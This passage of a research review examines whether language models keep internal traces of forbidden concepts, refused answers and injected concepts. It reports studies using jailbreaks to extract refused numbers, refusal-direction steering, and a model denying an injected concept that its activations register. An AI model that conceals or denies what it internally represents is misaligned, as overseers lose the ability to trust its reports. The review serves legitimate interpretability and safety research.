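The indirect prohibition, which describes the white bear without naming it, was meant to answer this objection. It rules out a probe that only detects the words "white bear", but the probes learned to recognise text about white bears, and a description of a large white arctic mammal is still such text. In Mistral, the largest gap for the indirect prohibition, 0.526, was at layer 0, so the separate embeddings of the words in the description were enough to produce it.

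Ramnauth and Scassellati ran a condition with the instruction "Do not mention flowers", but their tables of probe scores omit it. Those scores would have shown how much a prohibition changes the probe results regardless of its topic.

### Attention and leakage into the output

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that the concept's tokens received slightly less attention on average when the prompt prohibited the concept than when it asked for it, about 1.0% of the total against 1.2%. They had expected the prohibition to increase attention. Some attention heads in the middle layers did give the tokens more attention under the prohibition, and for head 4 in layer 14 the increase was 6.8 percentage points. Word order may contribute here too, because the concept's name comes nearer the end of the prompt that forbids it.

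The comparison with the unrelated prohibition is a better control, but it uses only seven pairs of prompts. Average attention did not differ reliably. The five heads with the largest differences had p-values (the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect) between 0.004 and 0.016. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so about 16 would have a p-value of 0.016 or lower by chance. Three of the five were also among the heads that differed most between the suppressed and mentioned conditions. This overlap is mildly encouraging, but both comparisons use suppressed prompts from the same set.

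The last part of the study measured how often Llama's outputs named the concept. They did so 48.3% of the time when the prompt asked for it, 10.0% in the absent condition and 12.3% under the unrelated prohibition. The reported rate was zero under the direct and indirect prohibitions, but that may be partly because the study's method excluded suppressed outputs that named the concept. The results cover 408 outputs for the absent condition and 375 for the direct prohibition. If the missing 33 were excluded for naming the concept, Llama broke the direct prohibition about 8% of the time.

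Ramnauth and Scassellati then scored how close each output was in meaning to the concept. In matched comparisons, outputs averaged 0.285 under the direct prohibition and 0.273 in the absent condition. They call it semantic leakage when a model avoids the word but stays near the subject. For instance, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

However, outputs under the unrelated prohibition were closer still, at 0.297. A model told not to mention flowers wrote text slightly closer to white bears than a model told not to mention white bears. Part of that difference could come from outputs that named the concept, which remained in the unrelated condition. But the absent condition also kept such outputs and still scored lowest. Any prohibition may raise the scores a little, so the difference of 0.012 is weak evidence that the forbidden concept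 influenced the text. A later section covers stronger tests, which use secret words that models carry into stories.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, do report a rebound, measured in the probability of the forbidden word. They gave nine open models prompts that named a topic, such as a trip to Paris, forbade a word, such as "Eiffel", and then added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. Their measure of rebound is

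$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(X \mid \ell) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(X \mid \ell \ge 0.95)\right],$$

where $X$ is the forbidden word and $\ell$ ranks the distracting text by length from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means that the word is twice as likely as it typically is after the longest distractors.

The baseline is the same word, forbidden in the same way, but further back in the text. Language models tend to repeat words they have recently read, so "do mention the Eiffel" might well produce a similar curve. The measure can't show that forbidding a word makes it more likely to appear than if it had never been named. By construction, it also averages zero at the longest distractors, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that rebound intensifies with longer ones. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 small, are base models that were not trained to treat "do not" as an order.

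Mann and colleagues also disabled attention heads one at a time and found that 27% of heads raised the forbidden word's probability, 30% lowered it and the rest had little effect. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence than any probe score that parts of the model actively promote the forbidden word, though this could still be ordinary copying of a recent word.

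### Thinking about a word while copying a sentence

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told a model to write out a given sentence and, while writing, either to think or not to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey measured activations only on the tokens of the reply, not the prompt. Since the reply is the same sentence in both conditions, any difference in those activations must come from the instruction.

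To build a concept vector for a word, Lindsey took the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that word and subtracted the average for other words. The strength of the concept at a token is the cosine similarity between the activation and this vector,

$$\cos(r, v) = \frac{r^\top v}{\lVert r \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

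In all nine Claude models tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, the internal trace of the word was stronger when the model was told to think about it than when it was told not to. The gap usually emerged in the second half of the network. It was about as large when the prompt promised a reward or a punishment for thinking about the word instead of giving a direct instruction. Positive or negative phrases that only mentioned the word, such as "There is no such thing as...", produced a much smaller gap or none, so the models were responding to more than the nearest "no" or "not".

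When models were told "don't think" about a word, their internal activations often remained more similar to that word's vector than to vectors for unrelated words. This was true on average in most of the models. Every prompt named the target word, so this experiment can't establish whether the extra similarity comes from the prohibition or simply from having read the word.

A replication on Gemma 3 27B added the missing condition, a prompt that asks for the sentence without naming the word. The replication used 50 words and 50 sentences. The model changed the sentence in 712 of the 2,500 "think" runs, usually by inserting the word, but in only 4 of the 2,500 "don't think" runs. The analysis excluded the changed sentences, which probably makes the "think" effect look smaller than it is.

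On the rest, "don't think" gave nearly the same result as never naming the word. Its excess over that baseline was at most a tenth of the excess under "think". Even the "think" effect was small compared with the variation among unrelated concept vectors, so the replication also used a tool that translates a single activation into a written description. Across eight words and 16 sentences, another language model scored each description from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the word.

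| Instruction | Mean score over tokens | Mean of each reply's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the word | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the word | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Word never named | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Sparse autoencoder features selected for each word showed the same pattern, firing under "think" and almost never under "don't think", though the researcher checked only a few of the feature selections by hand. In this model at least, a forbidden word leaves very little trace on the tokens of an unrelated reply, and that trace appears in brief spikes.

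A second replication covered 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. All of them represented the word above baseline when told to think about it. When told not to, they represented it near baseline, often slightly above. The gap between the two conditions showed no clear trend with model size. Because even the smallest model showed the gap, the researchers doubt that it requires anything like awareness of one's own states. They favour a mechanism Lindsey had suggested, in which the instruction tags the coming sentence as more or less worth attending to, and later attention heads respond to the tag.

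The largest study measured activation control in 25 models, using ten words and 50 sentences. It expressed most effects as $d'$, the difference between two averages divided by the random variation in the measurements. Nearly all the models raised a concept when asked to, often by a lot. A suppression score is positive if a model pushes a concept below its level with no instruction, and almost all of these scores were near zero. Under "don't think", the concept was already at about its no-instruction level, so the models had little left to suppress.

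The same study tested finer control:

- Asked to think about the word at intensity $k$ out of 4, most models could produce activations in the right order.
- Asked to think about it only at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, they raised it in the requested part, most reliably at the end.
- Asked to think about it only at a particular layer, no model succeeded.

Overall scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is full control, ranged from 0.06 to 0.54. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models, scored highest. In checkpoints of the open Olmo models, the score rose during pretraining and then levelled off, so the ability doesn't seem to come from training a model to be an assistant. When the models had to factorise the derivative of a polynomial, a harder task than copying, the requested concept stayed elevated and the answers were about as accurate as without the instruction.

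### Silent representations and ones that reach the output

Lindsey found that generations of Claude differed under the "think" instruction. In the Claude 3 models, the representation of the requested word stayed above baseline through the final layer. Lindsey likens this to a "motor impulse", as if the model were about to say the word. In Opus 4.1, the representation was strong in the middle layers but returned to baseline by the final layer, which Lindsey calls a "silent" representation.

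In the replication across 14 models, silent representations were clearest in the two largest Qwen3 models and did not appear in Tulu 3. The pattern can also vary by word within one model. In Qwen3 14B, the representation of "mirrors" faded before the final layer, but the representation of "denim" did not.

A representation that lasts to the final layer doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. Qwen and Gemma models whose "think" signal peaked in the last layers still gave the correct sentence high probability. The exception was the sentence's last token, where "think" often led models to predict a comma and continue the sentence. A modest shift towards "denim" makes no difference when the sentence being copied makes another word nearly certain. An open-ended task, such as describing a room, would be a fairer test of whether the signal can change the output.

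Lindsey also suggested that silent representations might fade because more capable models become confident of the next token earlier. In the 14-model replication, logit-lens measurements showed that confidence typically rose before the representation declined, but the words that faded earliest were not reliably the ones where confidence came earliest. The two timings were significantly correlated in only two models, and weakly in both.

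The signal for a forbidden word is weak to begin with, so the signal's return to baseline by the final layer provides almost no evidence about whether the model was suppressing the word.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Another experiment with copied sentences adds to the conflict because it finds a clear trace of the concept the model was told to ignore. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) read Claude models with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that lists words the model is disposed to say now or later. A concept almost never appeared at the top of the list when the model had no instruction about it. It appeared there on some trials when the model was told to "ignore X", though on far fewer than when it was told to "think about X". In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary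 for general readers, Anthropic says that forbidden concepts were much more active than ones that were never mentioned, and compares this to being told not to think of a white bear.

| Study | Tokens read | Baseline | Forbidden concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramnauth and Scassellati | Prompt included: all tokens, the concept's tokens or the last token | Same request without the concept | Far above |
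| Mann and colleagues | Next word after the distracting text | Same prohibition, much further back | Usually above |
| Lindsey | Copied sentence, averaged | Vectors for unrelated words | Above in most models |
| Replication in 14 models | Copied sentence, averaged | Vectors for unrelated words | Near, often slightly above |
| Replication in Gemma 3 27B | Copied sentence, averaged | Word never named | Barely above |
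| Measurement in 25 models | Copied sentence | No instruction about the word | About equal |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Copied sentence, best rank at any token and layer | No instruction about the concept | Clearly above |

Most of the disagreement comes from which tokens each study reads. Studies that include the prompt find the concept because the prompt names it, while studies that read only the reply find little of it. Both results can hold in a single run, with the concept strong on the instruction's tokens and almost absent from those of the reply. Ramnauth and Scassellati's last-token results fit this explanation, since the last-token reading depends least on the tokens that name the concept, and it is where the forbidden concept faded in the deeper layers.

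The result from Gurnee and colleagues differs mainly because of how they summarised each reply. They counted a trial as positive if the concept reached the top at any token and any layer. A reply of 15 tokens, read at 14 layers, would give 210 readings. If each had an independent 1% chance of showing the concept, at least one would show it in 88% of replies, yet the average reading would stay very low. The rate was near zero without an instruction, so noise doesn't explain these appearances. They are brief, like the spikes in Gemma, where the mean score under "don't think" was 1.2 and the mean highest score was 10.3.

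Gurnee and colleagues found that "don't think about X" suppressed a concept less than "ignore X", and that merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as much as an instruction to focus on it. This supports the view that what remains of a concept under a prohibition comes largely from naming it. If so, models resemble people told not to think of a white bear only in that naming something brings it to mind.

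None of these experiments gives much evidence about a suppressed disposition. A model copying a sentence about a crowded bus has no default tendency to write "bread", so forbidding bread suppresses nothing. The arctic prompts come closer, but the model named the concept in only 10% of cases when nothing forbade it. A better test would be to forbid something the model nearly always mentions by default, such as the Eiffel Tower in a description of the Paris skyline, and read only the reply. As with the cube-shaped Earth, the control would forbid something the model wouldn't have mentioned anyway, such as a lighthouse.

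### Representing "avoid bread"

Another objection to the copying experiments is that a model may represent "avoid bread" differently from "bread is the topic". To obey "don't think about bread", it presumably has to keep track of something like "avoid bread", which could lie along quite a different direction in activation space. A concept vector made from "Tell me about bread" would detect bread as a topic but might miss the state of avoiding it. A baseline reading would then mean only that bread isn't active as a topic.

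The objection applies to the "think" condition too. A model asked to think about bread at intensity 4 could be storing the instruction, including its topic and number, and that stored instruction could shape the activations. In the 25-model study, the researchers replied that this would still count as the kind of control they meant to measure, though they agreed that separating the possibilities would take more granular tasks. That answer is fair for their purpose, but it doesn't help someone who wants to conclude from the absence of a bread signal that nothing related to bread is present.

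The four failures under "don't think" in Gemma 3 27B show that the model keeps the prohibition available. They occurred when the sentence to be copied mentioned the forbidden thing. Told not to think about bread while copying "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", the model wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment". When snow was forbidden, it changed "covered with snow" to "covered with white". The model must have had access to the forbidden concept at those points to avoid it, even though bread is close to undetectable when the sentence is about something else.

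This doesn't have to involve a constant "avoid bread" signal on every token. A transformer can attend to the instruction from any later token, so the prohibition could stay on the prompt's tokens until the next word is about to be "bread". The spikes under the "think" instruction hint at this, since the requested concept in Gemma was strongest on words like "the" and "of", where its name could plausibly come next.

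Gurnee and colleagues found causal evidence that avoiding a word depends on representing it. In one example task, the model needed a concept's vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but not to name it, which depended on the vectors in late layers. The ordinary representation of a concept can therefore help a model avoid mentioning it, so finding that representation in the earlier layers is not evidence that the model is about to disobey.

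Gurnee and colleagues also found words that appear to track the instruction rather than the concept. In a test with 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" surfaced in the Jacobian lens on 93% of "don't think" trials, and "damn" on 82%. In the base model the figures were 17% and 30%, and neither appeared under "think". They tentatively suggest that the model is registering its own failure to suppress the thought, but acknowledge that the words could be a response to the instruction itself. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial, which left almost no successful suppressions for comparison.

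One could look for an "avoid" representation directly by training a probe to distinguish forbidden words from words that the prompt mentions in passing. The probe should use only activations from the reply, and it should be tested on words that were not in its training data, so that it can't succeed by detecting specific words such as "bread". Success would show that the reply's activations encode the prohibition, but not what the model would have said without it, because a model can be told to avoid bread whether or not it would have mentioned it.

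## Answers a model refuses or denies

A trained refusal is a better test for a suppressed disposition than an instruction to avoid white bears, because the prompt doesn't contain the withheld answer. If someone asks for the average IQ of bus drivers and the model declines, no number appears in the text, so a probe that recovers the model's number can't be picking it up from the question.

A model that refuses a question may still know the answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared how often models refuse each of a set of test questions on hazardous subjects with whether they answer it correctly in an exam. Refusal and accuracy were not significantly correlated, and models did about as well on the questions they usually refuse as on the others. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a similar gap on political subjects. Open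 models from Chinese developers often refuse, deflect or make false claims when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly.

This is evidence only of stored knowledge. Researchers have to look at activations to find out whether anything more survives. In 2024, Zhou, Yu and colleagues found in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining rather than in alignment. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues reported in *Who's asking?* that harmful content can persist in a model's earlier layers even when its output is safe.

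### Predicting a refused number from a neutral sentence

Shrivastava and Holtzman chose questions with numerical answers, such as the average IQ in a country or the percentage of people in an occupation who have a substance abuse problem. Many of these quantities are ill-defined, but the study only concerns what the model would say. The questions cover 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented names. The study used three small open chat models, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B.

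To get the numbers, Shrivastava and Holtzman used jailbreaks and recorded what the model answered. Separately, they gave the same model only the sentence "This document describes [entity]", with a country or an occupation filled in, and saved the activations at the last token in every layer. They then trained a ridge regression to predict the number from those activations and tested it on held-out entities. Their measure was the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat y$ and the model's numbers $y$:

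$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}.$$

The correlation coefficient is 1 if the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in $y$ that the best-fitting straight line accounts for.

The correlation between the probe's predictions and the models' answers exceeded 0.8 across models for the average IQ of a country, so the probe accounted for at least 64% of the variation in those answers. For occupations, Gemma 2 9B reached about 0.7 on most attributes and more than 0.9 on some. The two smaller models did considerably worse but reached about 0.6 in many cases, or 36% of the variation. Each figure comes from the layer that did best on the held-out data, which inflates weak results more than strong ones.

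The probes did much worse on political leaders and invented names. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that jailbroken answers may vary too much for a probe to predict, or that the models have no linear representation of these attributes. It would be odd if they had one for invented people, since a model asked how much a fictional person can deadlift has nothing to go on except any hints in the name. The failure on these questions is reassuring. They work a little like a control task, because a probe that predicted such numbers well would probably be exploiting something other than knowledge. The questions about political leaders included their time for running a mile, which a model is also unlikely to have learned.

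A more awkward problem is that the models didn't refuse many of the questions in the first place. These are some of the refusal rates:

| Question | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | Yi 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ in a country | 79% | 96% | 58% |
| Average IQ in an occupation | 80% | 84% | 22% |
| Substance abuse in an occupation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Percentage of women in an occupation | 10% | 100% | 7% |
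| Yearly income in an occupation | 0% | 100% | 93% |

The average across all models and questions was 63%. Gemma 2 9B states the income of any occupation when asked, so decoding that number from its activations is not evidence about suppression. The relevant results are those for IQ and substance abuse.

Even there, the correlation doesn't establish that the activations contain a figure for IQ. If a jailbroken model bases its answer for a country largely on the country's wealth, a probe that detects only wealth would predict the answer well. A text-only baseline, such as a regression on published statistics about each country, would help check for this.

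### Base-model probes and pairwise comparisons

The base models had never learned to refuse, so Shrivastava and Holtzman could ask them the questions directly. They trained probes on the base models' activations and answers, then applied them unchanged to the instruction-tuned models. For many attributes, these probes predicted the tuned models' jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the tuned models. Transfer worked best for countries and was often poor for political leaders and invented names, usually where the probes trained on the tuned models had also failed.

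This is better evidence than the first experiment, because the probe was not trained on the tuned model's activations or its jailbroken answers. Instruction tuning must have left some of these associations in roughly the same directions. It could still have changed them in ways that the Pearson correlation doesn't measure, such as raising the model's estimate for every country by 20 points.

Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on activations from the jailbreak runs, in which the model was reading the actual question. The correlation rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case with one of their two jailbreaks, while the change with the other ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. They call the improvement surprisingly small, and take it as preliminary evidence that jailbreaks draw on existing associations instead of making the model invent an answer. But a rise in correlation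 from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the share of variation explained from 49% to 64%, so some of the answer seems to form only once the model reads the question.

In the last experiment, the model had to say which of two entities had more of an attribute, for 15,000 random pairs of each type. A Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into a score $s$ for each entity, such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

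Shrivastava and Holtzman then compared the ranking by these scores with the ranking by the probe's predictions. In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation exceeded 0.7 for both the average IQ and the percentage of women in an occupation. Correlations were higher on average for countries, but this may be partly due to sampling. With 15,000 pairs, each country appears in about 135 comparisons, each occupation in 32 and each political leader in 13, so the scores for leaders are much noisier.

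They conclude that the model actively uses what the probe decodes. The experiment doesn't show this, because they didn't intervene on the activations. The comparisons also asked about the same attributes, and the models typically refused these questions too, so getting answers took another jailbreak. They were the same question in a different form, so it's no surprise that the answers agree. The study's example of real influence, a model that steers someone towards an easier degree because of their occupation, is hypothetical. And Gemma 2 9B refuses to give the percentage of women in an occupation only 10% of the time, so one of the two best examples involves hardly any suppression. A proper test would ablate the probe's direction and check whether the comparisons change.

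### Reading activations at the moment of refusal

The trace in all these experiments is stored knowledge. The model has been through refusal training, but the neutral sentence contains no question, so it doesn't trigger a refusal. The activations therefore show what the model associates with a country. They don't show whether the model still works out a number when it refuses to give one, or whether the refusal prevents it from doing so. In the terms used earlier, the disposition could be either masked or finkish.

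In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), models were instructed to withhold an answer and never gave it. A linear decoder still recovered the answer every time from the activations at the token where the model went on to refuse, so a model can refuse without erasing the answer from its activations.

This result is weaker evidence about trained refusals, because the model was instructed to refuse. The set-up is closer to instructing a model to keep a secret, which a later section covers. The decoder was also just as accurate on comparison tasks with no refusal, so its score isn't evidence of anything specific to refusing. The paper makes this point too, and concludes that recovering an answer doesn't show that the model uses it. The perfect score would also be stronger evidence with a control task for comparison.

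Models that write out their reasoning before answering can leave traces in plain text. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics. Only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. But for 11.1% of the valid answers, the reasoning contained keywords from the topic and the answer contained none. Anyone with access to the reasoning can see this without a probe, though a keyword there shows only that the model mentioned the topic, not that it had an answer to give.

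### Harmfulness and refusal

A refusing model may also represent why it is refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a request's harmfulness and the model's refusal lie along different directions in activation space. Part of the evidence is that activations group by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the user's request, but by whether the model will refuse at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. At that later token, the activations for a harmful request that the model wrongly accepts therefore resemble those for a harmless request.

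The causal test followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model answered "No" for harmless requests. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", as if the model now judged the request harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which the study interprets as an unchanged judgement.

That last inference is weak because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might push the model towards that word however it judges the request. The experiment does show that the two directions have different effects. Asking whether the request is harmless could show whether the judgement itself survives. The model would then answer "Certainly" if its judgement were unchanged, so a push towards "No" would be easy to detect.

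*HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and trains models to couple them. However, high probe scores for harmfulness can be misleading. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. Early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 after they reworded the test prompts, so much of the signal had come from telltale words. The directions also changed noticeably between pretraining and instruction tuning. This work is exploratory and covers only one model, but it suggests that the good transfer in Shrivastava and Holtzman's study may not extend to every kind of representation.

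A signal for harmfulness is a trace of a judgement about the request. A model can represent a request for a dangerous recipe as harmful without encoding the recipe.

Refusals also have many causes, some unrelated to harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a refusal direction for each of eleven categories, using at least 32 refusable prompts and as many benign ones per category. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The similarity was only 0.13 between the directions for one general set of unsafe requests and for incomplete requests, where the model lacks the information it needs. Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and benign requests more often. The choice of direction mainly changed the style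 of the refusal, such as whether the model raised a moral objection or asked for missing context.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal in six models, using 213 matched sets of four prompts. At every layer, activations for the two kinds of refusal were less alike than those for their matched controls. A shared prompt template therefore can't explain whatever the refusals have in common.

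Shrivastava and Holtzman's data include two kinds of refusal, and the difference matters for their results. A model may decline to give the IQ of an occupation because the question is offensive, or decline to give an invented person's age because there is no answer. Only the first kind is likely to hide an answer.

### Refusals that depend on the chat template

The template tokens between a request and the reply are always the same, but attention can still carry information about the request to their positions. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusals in six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families depend on these tokens. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length, and measured the attention from the last token before the reply to the request and to the template.

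On harmful requests, attention shifted from the request towards the template. In one head of Llama 3 8B, for example, it moved from the noun "tea" in the request to the word "assistant" in the template. Attention alone doesn't show that the template affects the decision, so Leong and colleagues also used patching. They built a compliance score from the difference between average final-layer activations on harmless and harmful requests, and this score separated the two kinds of request with 98.7% accuracy. They then replaced the information that attention heads read from one region of a harmful prompt with the corresponding information from a harmless prompt.

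Replacing what the attention heads read from the template raised the compliance score substantially, even with only a few heads, while replacing what they read from the request itself had much less effect in most models. Leong and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on the template when deciding whether to refuse.

The result is compatible with a model that assesses the request thoroughly. The template's activations came from a run on the harmful request, so they could already hold a summary of it by the time the last token reads them, and patching the request at that stage may be too late. The experiment does show where the relevant information sits just before the reply, which fits the finding that activations at the end of the template cluster by whether the model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* also suggests a gradual build-up. It used the tuned lens to track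 the probability of a typical refusal word in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and found that this probability accumulated from about layer 11.

Training can affect how much a model depends on its chat template. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studied distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Adding the original model's refusal direction to small models distilled without the template reduced harmful replies in all three model families tested. This preliminary result suggests that distillation without the template had left them with a weaker refusal signal.

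The template's role is less clear in models that reason before they reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* and found that fixing the text of the reasoning made the outcome much less variable, so much of the decision must depend on what the model writes. In the distilled models, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could completely determine whether the model refused. A probe at the end of the template would read such a model before it had decided whether to refuse.

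### Answerability and abstention

One experiment tested whether Llama 3.1 8B represents that a question is unanswerable. It used SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions, about a third of which are unanswerable, for example because they are subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, where guessing would give 50%. But the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. A probe for whether it would correctly abstain reached 74.1% at best.

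The full counts make the separation look even starker:

| | Model answered | Model abstained | Share abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1,696 | 641 | 27% |
| Unanswerable | 780 | 252 | 24% |

The model abstained slightly more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Among the unanswerable questions, those it answered lay further towards the unanswerable end of the probe's direction (−1.82 on average) than those it declined (−1.47). So whatever the probe detects doesn't seem to drive abstention.

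The probe may not have detected answerability, either. The answerable questions came from existing trivia collections, while the unanswerable ones were assembled separately for SelfAware, so a probe could do well by recognising the style of a trivia question. A question also counted as answerable if somebody could answer it, even if Llama could not, so declining an obscure trivia question can be sensible. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, with a human check of only 15 replies, and the experiment did not include steering.

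Nothing overrides the model's behaviour here, so this isn't a suppressed disposition. Still, a model may have an answer when it abstains, and it may answer a question that it internally represents as unanswerable.

### Denying an injected concept

A model can also deny something about its own processing. Lindsey tested whether Claude models notice when a researcher adds a concept vector to their activations. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues asked whether a model that says it noticed nothing might still register the added vector internally.

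Researchers used Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, an open model with 64 layers. They added a vector for a concept such as "death" or "bread" to layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a fixed opening exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model could only detect a difference through its stored activations for the earlier tokens.

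By default, the model almost always denied an injection, with a probability of "yes" of 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. In the logit lens, however, "yes" became more likely after an injection than without one from about layer 48, and its probability approached 100% between layers 58 and 62. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The signal therefore emerged late in the 64-layer model, although Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe it as emerging in the middle layers.

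This looks like an overridden answer, and several controls support that reading. Injecting random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the output, and injecting a concept hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions. The signal also carried some information about which of nine concepts was present: 0.61 of a possible 3.17 bits with the default prompt.

On control questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, an injection also raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, this rise was larger than the one on the question about injection. An injection may therefore make a model less likely to answer "no" to any difficult question. Ordinary late processing might also explain part of the sharp fall in the last layers, as in the classification experiment described earlier.

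The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. After a document explaining how a model could detect an injection, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. With a vaguer question, meaningless filler text gave the highest accuracy, 84%, so the first result doesn't prove that the right information releases an honest answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The fall in the final layers, however, appeared in all three models tested.

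Researchers also disagree about what the model detects. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models notice something unusual and then guess what it was. In its experiments, wrong guesses had no conceptual relation to the injected concept, and correct identification fell sharply when the steering stopped before the reply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did stop the steering, and still obtained 1.66 bits of information about the concept with their best prompt. But the results varied widely between concepts. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and never identified "cats" or "bread". The model also chose from a list, which is easier than naming a concept unaided, because a leftover bias towards "programming" could be enough for the model to pick it without any awareness of an injection.

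It is unclear why the model denies the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that introspection and refusal are in tension in many current models, so the training that teaches models to refuse might also cause the denial. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this. Running it on the base model, which hasn't had that training, would help to do so.

### A representation that alignment changed

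Most of the evidence so far fits the view that training hides things without removing them. But *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a case where training altered the representation itself. The study compared base and aligned versions of Llama 3 on racial stereotypes, using explicit and implicit prompts. The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" is related to a word such as "revolver". The implicit prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

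In the 70B models, alignment cut biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts it raised them from 64.1% to 91.4%, where an unbiased model would score 50%. One could imagine that the aligned model still takes "black" to mean a race and conceals it. Sun and colleagues tested this in the smaller 8B models. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" into a new prompt that asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed:

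$$\text{race-blind score} = \Delta P(\text{colour}) - \Delta P(\text{race}).$$

A positive score means that the activations lean towards colour.

| Words in the implicit prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", marked as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The aligned model treated the ambiguous words almost exactly like colours, while the base model retained both meanings. The low score for names shows that the aligned model can still represent race and outputs "race" when its activations encode it, so the high score for "black" and "white" isn't just a result of the model avoiding the word.

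Sun and colleagues think the model's safeguards respond to race and don't activate when it reads "black" and "white" as colours. To test this, they replaced the activations for the two words with ones from a prompt that was clearly about race. Biased answers in the aligned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the replacement worked best in the early layers. Supplying a racial reading should have made little difference if the model already had one that was hidden from the output. The remaining bias is well above 50%, so the missing reading can explain only part of it.

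This is consistent with the results on countries and occupations, which concern what a model associates with an unambiguous name. Sun and colleagues' aligned model also kept its associations with names, but it interpreted an ambiguous word in context differently from the base model. A researcher looking for a suppressed racial reading of "black" in these prompts would find less of it in the aligned model than in the base model, even though the aligned model's answers were more biased.

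## Default beliefs under an assigned role

A model that refuses a question gives no answer, while a model playing a flat-earther contradicts its usual answer. The role-playing model's activations may still represent the Earth as round. After a one-line role prompt they usually do, at least in the sense that a good probe can tell a true reply from a false one. After a long conversation in character, a similar probe can label true replies as false and false replies as true.

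### What "default belief" means

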